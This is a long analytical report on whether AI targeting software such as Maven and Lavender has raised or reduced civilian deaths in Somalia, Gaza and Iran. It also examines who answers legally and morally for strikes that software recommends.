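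In each case, evidence against the strike was available but did not change the decision. The Sides had judged the airliner non-hostile, the child was visible on the Kabul video, and the analyst had recorded the change at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI can speed up that kind of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

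### How far to trust the inquiries

Unlike the original staff, investigators know how each strike turned out. A small shape on the Kabul video is much easier to recognise once you know that a child died in the courtyard. The 2019 note about Minab also stands out now, but an analyst searching the same tool before the war might have found thousands of notes about harmless changes. It would be better to judge the Kabul crew by mixing their footage with video of other courtyards, showing it to analysts who don't know the outcome, and counting how many spot the child in time.

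Inquiries also tend to examine failures. If a crew on another ship had misread a display and then noticed the mistake, few people outside the Navy would have heard about it. At Minab, investigators would need to know how many other targets carried the same warnings and how many of those were still military. Suppose staff had bypassed 500 warnings. If only one building had changed use, the warnings would have been a poor guide to which one it was, but if 50 had changed, approving the list would look much more reckless. Someone should have checked the school in either case, but the numbers would affect how the military should design its warnings and use its analysts' time.

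Secrecy is a particularly serious problem in the Minab investigation. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers, even though commanders still carrying out strikes could have learned from them. The military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A U.S. official disputed that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny and told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Both accounts come from anonymous sources. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings as of 26 November. After the Kabul strike, it had accepted responsibility within a month.

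Unnamed officials may tell the truth but leave out whatever embarrasses their own organisation. Intelligence officers have reason to stress the warnings that commanders bypassed, and commanders the bad data that intelligence officers gave them. People who want the military to use more AI have reason to blame human error. The reports agree well on the outdated record, which fits the satellite pictures, so that part is fairly secure. The commanders' motives and the role of AI are much less certain.

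Militaries investigating themselves have a similar conflict of interest. Naval officers investigated the Vincennes, and Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs first called the Kabul strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after newspaper reporters published their own reconstruction. The inspector general was outside the chain of command for the strike, but he was a serving Air Force general. The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, but Central Command has held the report since April.

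Outsiders can't easily replace these investigators, though. Members of the Vincennes crew remembered the plane descending, and without the ship's data recordings an inquiry might have believed them. The equivalent evidence for Minab would be the logs from Maven and the target databases, which might show who saw each warning, how long they looked at it and what they did next. Airwars could name the dead without the military's help, but it has no access to those logs.

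## What the record of deployed systems shows

To find out whether a military harms more or fewer civilians after it adopts decision-support systems, researchers have to compare many strikes rather than investigate single ones. Outside groups have tried to do this in Somalia, Gaza and Iran. In Somalia and Gaza, recorded civilian deaths rose after militaries began using the software heavily. But commanders were also carrying out far more strikes under looser rules, and either change could have raised the toll without any software.

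### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, U.S. special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

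The software seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, and nothing in the published account suggests that it labelled the vehicle hostile. People made that judgement during the raid. But if the software hadn't flagged the vehicle, the three men would probably have got home. A detector can contribute to civilian deaths without making an error, because it gives hurried people more objects to judge. Commanders still have good reason to want one, since a vehicle full of fighters could have killed the raiding troops.

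The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the project, so any earlier count of civilians harmed in AI-assisted strikes would have left out these three men.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the counts. The last row of the table is calculated from them:

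| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

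The rise in the toll per strike is weak evidence. Roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A single very bad strike could also account for 19 deaths.

Looser U.S. strike rules are the obvious rival explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, while the military relied more on private contractors. Looser rules would probably raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

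The rules seem the better explanation, because they directly allowed strikes that commanders previously had to refuse. But Maven may have added to the effect. Its aims included finding more targets, and looser rules let commanders attack more of them.

Airwars' records might help to separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven. The rules were loosened before Maven arrived, so the records include some months with loose rules and no Maven. If strikes and deaths had already risen in those months, Maven can't have caused that part of the rise. The comparison would cover few strikes, so the answer would be rough.

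The counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older summary of its data, says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Responsibility for the records thus changed hands halfway through the "after" period, and a more thorough collector would find more deaths. The older summary's estimate of at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 is also lower than the 104 counted in the new analysis for just four years. The older summary includes only strikes that the U.S. declared or probably carried out, so the new analysis may include weaker allegations.

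Official figures are much less believable. U.S. Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Amnesty International's Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as his organisation could tell, the command did not investigate on the ground. None of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had spoken to an official about the attacks.

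Manson writes that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If so, it was a poor place to introduce untested software or to measure its effect.

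Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia is well supported. The Intercept's headline for the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is worded less carefully. It is literally true but encourages readers to blame the software.

### Lavender and the rules in Gaza

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes several targeting systems that Israel's military has used in Gaza. The Gospel identifies buildings, Lavender identifies suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, and Where's Daddy tracks people through their phones.

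Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report in the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six intelligence officers. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (quoted in Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). According to +972, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, based on a sample of its output.

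If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Five officers spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about a week. Twenty officers spending ten minutes on each would need about eight weeks. Although that is a long time in a war, the military could have checked the names in order and attacked only the people it had checked. The time pressure was therefore at least partly the military's choice, unlike the pressure on a crew watching a truck that is about to leave.

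The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military says human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law of armed conflict.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that combines intelligence about people could produce the list the officers described, and an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name still formally makes the final decision. The dispute is about how carefully analysts checked the names. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of one stage of the war, though later writing, including the Arab Reform Initiative's, often presents it as the army's general practice. The officers' account is fairly credible because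 they had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless, but outsiders can't check it without the system's logs.

By then, the military had also sharply raised its casualty thresholds. The usual limit was up to 20 civilians, but the Arab Reform Initiative, citing The New York Times, reports that the military permitted harm to more than 100 civilians case by case.

Later evidence covers the overall death toll rather than the software. Israeli military data from May 2025 indicate that 83% of the Palestinians killed in Gaza were civilians, according to the Arab Reform Initiative. The Guardian and +972 reported the data that August. They compared the roughly 8,900 fighters listed as dead or probably dead in an intelligence database with a total of about 53,000 deaths. This method counts any dead fighter missing from the database as a civilian, so the true civilian share is probably lower,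 though it would still be very high if the database had missed several thousand fighters. The Arab Reform Initiative reports that the military had extended its use of the same tools to southern Lebanon by 2026.

An invented example helps to separate the software from the rules. Suppose software marks 1,000 men, 10% of them wrongly, and the military strikes each man at home. The rules let each strike kill an average of five bystanders:

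| Change | Strikes | Civilians misidentified and killed | Bystanders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| The software never marks the wrong man | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Stricter rules cut bystander deaths to one per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Analysts without software find only 100 men | 100 | 10 | 500 | 510 |

In this example, software that never misidentified anyone would save only 12% of the civilians, because most of them die in strikes on correctly identified men. Stricter rules would save far more, but so would fewer targets, and the software supplies the targets. The effects of the rules and the number of targets multiply, so no fixed share of the deaths can be attributed to either the rules or the software.

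There is good evidence that software helped Israel keep up its pace of strikes. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites +972's finding that, before October 2023, the air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. The Gospel allowed it to find new ones much faster. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, The Washington Post similarly found that the military used AI to keep up the pace after it had exhausted a target list compiled over several years. If that's right, the software helped determine how many strikes there were, while the rules set how many civilians each strike could kill.

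### The 2026 war in Iran

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the system supported almost all U.S. strikes in the campaign.

CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with earlier wars. U.S. forces opened the 1991 Gulf War with strikes on 150 targets, according to Airwars. In Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, describes the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. The number of aircraft and missiles available must also explain much of the pace.

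The evidence that Maven reduces the number of staff needed is clearer. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

Vision of Humanity reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 100 people split that work evenly, each would have six minutes per decision. The actual average in Iran was about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people shared the decisions, so outsiders can't calculate each person's workload.

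Even with Maven, people still had to identify each new target, confirm the identification and plan the attack, which was slow work. The United States and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets by the 14th day of the air campaign, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says they probably added targets more slowly as the original list ran out.

*Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a joint brief by the Iranian human rights group HRA, Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that at least 1,443 civilians, including 217 children, had been killed by 23 March. Airwars documented at least 130 incidents of civilian harm in that period, including attacks on healthcare, schools and residential areas. The deadliest day was 9 March, when almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians. Roughly a tenth of the deaths recorded in the campaign were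 at the school in Minab.

The counts differ widely on how many of the dead were civilians. HRANA's *Day 39 of U.S. and Israeli Attacks on Iran* (2026) lists 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people whose status was unclear, so civilians made up between 47% and 66% of its total. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) puts the civilian share at 13.5%, mainly because it counts several times as many military deaths. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026) reports that sources converge, but its range for civilian deaths runs from 1,030 to 2,362.

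Dividing recorded civilian deaths by declared targets gives a crude rate for comparing campaigns. Most of the figures below come from Airwars. The 2026 target count adds the 13,000 U.S. targets to at least 7,500 that Israel struck in the first two weeks:

| Campaign | Targets declared | Civilian deaths recorded | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, from October 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | Over 6,000 in the first month | About 40 to 55 |
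| United States in Yemen, 2025 | Over 1,000 | At least 258 | About 25 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | Over 200 | About 22 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | At least 271 | About 17 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | At least 20,500 | 1,030 to 2,362 | About 5 to 12 |

The table mainly shows that differences between wars can easily hide whatever effect the software has. The campaign in Iran had the most targets and the lowest rate, and nearly all of the American targets were struck with Maven's help. Gaza has the highest rate, and Israel also used AI heavily there. But Gaza is one of the most crowded places on earth, while many of the targets in Iran were air defences and command posts. Airwars also warns that militaries release differing amounts and types of information, and that it is very hard to estimate civilian harm directly from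 the number of munitions dropped.

Civilians continued to die after the campaign's first 40 days. In early September, a strike on a wedding in the southern Iranian town of Kuhestak killed five people and wounded 67, according to *U.S. military reviewing deadly strike on Iranian wedding* (Ravid, 2026). A Reuters analysis found that a U.S. munition had probably hit the site directly, and Vice President JD Vance said the United States was investigating (Tabrizy, Carron and colleagues, 2026, *US probes Iran wedding strike that analysis shows was likely direct hit*). Three months later, Ziabari (2026) was still asking where the official investigation was in *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. Nobody has publicly established whether software helped select the target.

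### The case that software has reduced harm

Supporters argue plausibly that software could protect civilians. Stanley told Breaking Defense that people and machines both make mistakes, and that the right team of the two could "drastically reduce the errors". A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection.

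Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the global no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir's tools can also search phone locations, social media and reports from aid workers for signs of civilians. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations over Afghanistan, says that planners in 2015 sometimes waited more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, and that they had to be certain some strikes would cause no collateral damage. Better information could give commanders that certainty sooner, but Deptula blames policy for the delays. Software that speeds up approval could also lead commanders to approve more strikes.

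*V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a Substack essay by benvanroo, describes a decline in civilian harm over half a century as weapons and intelligence became more precise. Modern bombs land within metres of the aimpoint, so the remaining problem is deciding where to aim them. The essay cites Larry Lewis's finding that civilian casualties repeatedly came from misidentification, old intelligence and incomplete knowledge of how people in an area live. These are all problems of information, which AI processes.

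This is a good argument for trying the software, but it isn't evidence that the software has worked. Most of the decline came before AI targeting, and according to the essay, the trend is uneven and the analysis doesn't control for other variables. More precise weapons also don't protect civilians whom staff have mistaken for the enemy; at Barisha, the helicopters hit the vehicle they aimed at.

Supporters have difficulty showing that the software saves lives, because casualty records don't include deaths that were prevented. If a tool finds a family in a building and the commander cancels the strike, Airwars has no deaths to count. The military and Palantir could partly solve this by publishing how often users cancelled or changed a strike after a check found civilians nearby, but neither appears to have done so. Without such figures, the case for reduced harm depends on demonstrations and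 on claims by people who buy or sell the software.

### Why public data can't settle the question

Outsiders don't know which strikes involved AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that, without privileged access, it is difficult to identify the precise role AI systems played in a particular use of force. The U.S. military may not know either. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

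When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of U.S. civilian harm assessments and reports that they don't examine the technology used to choose the target. If the military keeps no usable record of this, declassifying its files wouldn't produce the missing data.

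To judge how AI affects civilian harm, researchers would need to know what the software produced, what people did with it and what they would probably have done without it. They would also need records of strikes that commanders considered and rejected. Labelling a strike "AI used" would not be enough, because software might find a vehicle, summarise a report about its owner or rank the aircraft that could hit it, and each use affects civilians differently.

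Even with perfect labels, few wars allow a fair comparison of strikes with and without targeting software. Suppose software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 15%. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia covers 217 strikes in four years. The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes, but Maven supported nearly all the American ones, so there are almost none without it for comparison.

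Death tolls are harder to compare than the share of harmful strikes, because a few attacks can dominate them. The Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is over half of Airwars' minimum estimate of civilian deaths for the entire 52-day campaign. If commanders had cancelled those two strikes for any reason, the estimate would have been about half as high.

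Official information is also getting scarcer. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that U.S. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that it had announced 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December. Cooper told a Senate hearing that his command had not investigated a long list of reported civilian casualties in Iran, according to Common Dreams.

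The military could do a much better study itself. Units receive new software at different times, so analysts could compare units that already have it with similar units still waiting for it, in the same war and under the same rules. They would have to log the software's output for every proposed strike and investigate a random sample of the sites afterwards.

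## Who answers for errors

A person approved each of the strikes described so far, but when software recommends a target, other people also help to cause the mistake, including those who built the system, set the pace of work or cut the staff. The law offers four main ways to hold someone responsible, and an invented case shows the result of each.

Software flags a schoolteacher's house as the home of an armed group's commander, because the teacher now owns a phone the commander once used. An analyst has twenty seconds to look at a name, a map and a score, and approves the house as a target. The strike kills the teacher and five relatives. The analyst's superior had ordered the team to check houses at that pace, 300 in 100 minutes, and both knew that the software was wrong about one house in ten.

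### War crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. The analyst believed the house was a military target, and an honest mistake like that normally rules out the first crime, even if the analyst was careless. The second depends on the harm and the military advantage people expected, so the wrong identification doesn't prove that crime either.

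Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it could be, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their own statute as requiring that the accused meant the result or was virtually certain of it. Under the tribunal's approach, a prosecutor could argue that the analyst was reckless because they knew about the errors and approved the house without a real check. The analyst could answer that acting on a 90% chance of being right isn't obviously reckless, and that nobody had allowed more than twenty seconds for the check.

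The superior may be in a worse legal position than the analyst. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses the reported 10% error rate of Israel's Lavender system. It argues that a military that relies on such a system accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack, which makes the state responsible and could make individuals guilty of war crimes. In the invented case, the analyst knows only that this house has a 10% chance of being the wrong one, while the superior knows that about 30 of the 300 houses will be wrong.

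The difficulty with this argument is that expecting mistakes is not the same as aiming at civilians. Every army in a long war knows it will hit some civilians by mistake, and human analysts make errors too. The argument is much stronger if the superior could easily have prevented most of the errors, for example by allowing five minutes per house, and chose not to.

A trial might never happen. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, although it claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member. In most cases a country would have to prosecute its own personnel.

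### Command responsibility

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so this rule seems like the natural way to hold a commander responsible.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. An analyst's honest mistake isn't a crime, and software can't commit one. Command responsibility can therefore fail to apply even when the superior's orders made an honest mistake likely. The superior could still be guilty of a crime for giving the orders, but prosecutors would have to prove the superior's own intent or knowledge.

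Devitt (2022), an Australian researcher on military AI, cites an argument that responsible commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use. If courts applied this to targeting software, a commander who had never asked about its error rate couldn't use that ignorance as an excuse, but the courts would still need to find that an underlying crime had been committed.

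### Military discipline

Military discipline covers carelessness as well as crime. In U.S. military law, for instance, a service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence alone, and commanders can reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial.

Discipline is the easiest of the four routes to use, and the most likely to hold only the analyst responsible. The outcome for the analyst depends on the written procedure. If it required only a quick look, the analyst did the job. If it also required recent imagery, which takes two minutes to load, the analyst broke a rule that nobody could have followed at the ordered pace. An investigator can easily prove that the analyst skipped this step, but the order to check 300 houses may not have broken any written rule.

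### State responsibility

A state answers for what its armed forces do, so the teacher's surviving family would need to show that the state broke a rule, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but not which person was at fault. The invented case is fairly strong on this point because the house could not move, so the military could have spent longer checking it.

If staff take every feasible precaution and still make a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say the state has broken no rule and owes nothing, though it might offer a voluntary payment. A state that does break a rule owes reparation, but few courts can hear a claim against it without its consent, and victims' relatives usually can't bring one themselves.

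### Whether machines create a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because it is unjust to blame people for machine behaviour they could not adequately control. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, extend the worry to teams in which a person still decides. In one hypothetical, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed its vehicles as military, but they are carrying refugees. They point out that when people and machines pass information back and forth, it becomes hard to say which of them made a particular decision. They argue that liability should depend on how the two interacted.

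Learning software didn't create the gap in responsibility, though it may make honest mistakes more common or harder to trace. Criminal law leaves many such mistakes unpunished on purpose. In the case of the house, the analyst couldn't tell that the phone had changed hands, the programmers had never heard of the teacher, and the superior never saw the file. But a clerk with a card index could have caused the same deaths by copying down an old address, and probably nobody would have gone to prison for that either.

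Governments mostly hold that people always remain answerable. In 2019 the members of the UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to machines. People who expect to answer for a decision also have a reason to check it.

"Answerable" has several meanings. Devitt uses a list from a 2023 declaration on responsible AI that distinguishes between causing an event, being morally accountable for it, being legally liable for it and having a duty to act. The analyst helped to cause the deaths and had a duty to check, but doesn't necessarily deserve the blame. Amoroso and colleagues argue that if the conditions of the job make checking impossible, only a "procedural façade of control" remains. An approval given under those conditions records who approved the target but doesn't make the target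 more likely to be correct.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident they only partly controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, along with those who designed it or decided how many people would run it.

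Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alerts distracted its drivers. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so the driver had no partner to watch for hazards or help her stay alert. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Devitt incorrectly writes that the judge found her solely liable.

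The case also illustrates the best objection to the idea, which is that bad design can make a failure likely without making the person blameless. The driver was using her phone, and she could probably have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. The analyst in the invented case could have complained about the pace or refused to approve houses without a proper check. If we excuse everyone who works inside a badly designed system, few people will feel obliged to object to it.

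Amoroso and colleagues quote an argument that operators who override the machine expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, while those who accept its advice can blame the machine. This seems to contradict the crumple zone, but both could be true of the same analyst. A superior is likely to notice if the analyst rejects a target and a militant escapes, which pushes the analyst to approve. If the teacher then dies, outsiders are likely to ask who approved the house, and the analyst is punished for approving it.

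### Operators without real control

According to Devitt, someone can be blamed only if they were free to decide, understood the situation and were able to act. She calls people who take the blame without meeting these conditions "cooked apples", in contrast to the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately. The analyst was formally free to reject the house as a target, but had little idea why the software had flagged it and no time to find out.

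Operators may also blame themselves. Soldiers who take on more guilt than their role in a large system justifies can suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Devitt also describes the opposite danger, that people feel detached and treat the software as responsible. Her evidence on distress comes mainly from drone crews rather than users of targeting software. She cites a 2019 Air Force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and notes that most do the job without such harm.

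She proposes asking operators whether, at each point in a decision, they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement, and capable of deciding. Their answers could help a military find the steps where human control is only nominal, ideally during exercises, before anyone dies.

An operator who felt powerless may still have had a choice. After a fatal mistake, operators have a motive to remember having had none, though a conscientious one may accept too much of the blame. Interviews with operators are useful for finding bad procedures, but they are weak evidence of who was at fault.

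### What happened after real strikes

The table adds one strike that Devitt discusses, an American gunship's 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. It also adds Israel's 1 April 2024 attack on an aid convoy in Gaza, which killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen.

| Strike | Consequences for individuals | Response of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No punishment; the captain later received a medal for his period in command | Expressed regret; in 1996 agreed to pay victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability |
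| Kunduz, 2015 | Discipline for a general, the aircrew and troops on the ground; no criminal charges | Apologised and made condolence payments |
| Barisha, 2019 | None announced | Rejected the survivor's claim; never released its second review |
| Kabul, 2021 | No punishment | Admitted the mistake and offered payments |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Two officers dismissed and three senior commanders reprimanded | Admitted a grave mistake within days |
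| Minab, 2026 | None announced | Has not publicly accepted responsibility |

No one is publicly known to have faced a criminal trial over any of these strikes. When militaries punished anyone, they used disciplinary measures. After Kunduz, U.S. Central Command said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. A prosecutor in the invented case would face the same obstacle of lack of intent.

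These cases only modestly support the crumple-zone theory. No one, including the operators, was punished after the Vincennes and Kabul strikes. The defense secretary rejected a recommendation to censure one of the Vincennes' officers. After Kunduz, a general was among those punished, though Devitt treats the case as an example of a crumple zone because nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had failed. Israel put the heaviest blame for the aid convoy on the middle of the chain of command, dismissing a colonel and a major while more senior commanders kept their posts.

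Outside pressure may matter more than the type of mistake. Six of the seven aid workers were foreigners, mostly from countries friendly to Israel, and the Kunduz hospital belonged to the international charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The victims at Barisha were farm workers with no such backing. But six well-known strikes are too few to prove this, and they leave out the many that drew no attention. No inquiry has publicly traced any of the six to a wrong recommendation by a machine, so these cases don't show whom a military would blame for that kind of error.

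### The unpublished findings on Minab

The Minab inquiry could be the first major test of who answers for errors involving AI, because the unreleased review reportedly cites over-reliance on it. On 12 March 2026, 121 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. Semafor reported that they also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a war crime. The Pentagon replied only that Central Command had appointed an investigator and would share the results with Congress.

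On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). That month, President Trump said he didn't think the United States was responsible.

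In July, 25 Democratic senators demanded the full investigation into a strike on a school in Iran, a version for the public, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. None of the four demands in their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff, is about who will be punished. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was still under way (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

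In a CNN story that Egypt Independent republished, an official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is plausible, and to be expected when many people contribute to an error. But according to Common Dreams, another of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". The military could have published that much while it examined the rest.

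On 8 October about 50 House members set a new deadline of 26 October. In their letter (Office of Representative Crow, 2026), they asked when the findings would appear, what had changed in targeting since the strike and how many other inquiries into civilian deaths in Iran the military had opened. A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg story. The Pentagon hadn't released it by 26 November.

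If the press accounts are right, senior commanders came closest to recklessness at Minab, because they approved targets despite warnings that the records were old. A prosecutor would need to know whether the commanders understood that the list might include schools or only that some files were out of date. Just Security argues for a credible investigation and for holding individuals responsible where merited, which outsiders can't judge until they see the evidence.

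### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the hypothetical strike would first need to establish what the system showed the analyst. Investigators would need more than a written summary. They would need a copy of the screen as the analyst saw it, with the score, the date of each image and any warning, and a list of the information the system held but didn't display. If the phone's change of owner was in a file that the analyst would have had to open separately, the system's design is partly at fault.

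Investigators would also need to know how long the analyst looked at the target and how long other analysts took. An analyst who spent twenty seconds on a house when most colleagues spent four minutes may have been careless, but if everyone spent twenty seconds, the cause is probably the workload. The length of the queue and the orders about pace would help settle the question. Time on screen is only a rough measure of attention, because a person can stare at a display without taking it in.

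The third record covers what people overrode, including the warnings they dismissed and the recommendations they rejected, and why. Investigators need this for the whole team over weeks. An analyst who had rejected one house in ten was probably checking them, while one who had approved 2,000 in a row probably wasn't. If the superior had reprimanded people for rejecting too many, that would be important evidence about the superior.

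Finally, an inquiry needs the version of the software that was running, its settings, and a copy of its data from that moment. Suppose an update raised the error rate from 4% to 10% the day before the strike. Investigators who tested a later, corrected version might find nothing wrong and blame the analyst. With the original version, settings and data, they could rerun the case, see whether the software still flagged the house, and ask who had approved the update.

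Some of these records may already exist. Devitt reports that Palantir, in marketing its military AI platform, promises a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do. She adds that the material doesn't clearly explain how operators can verify the information the system gives them. A record is also useful only if investigators can find it, and Central Command apparently couldn't find one when reporters asked about its 2024 strike in Iraq.

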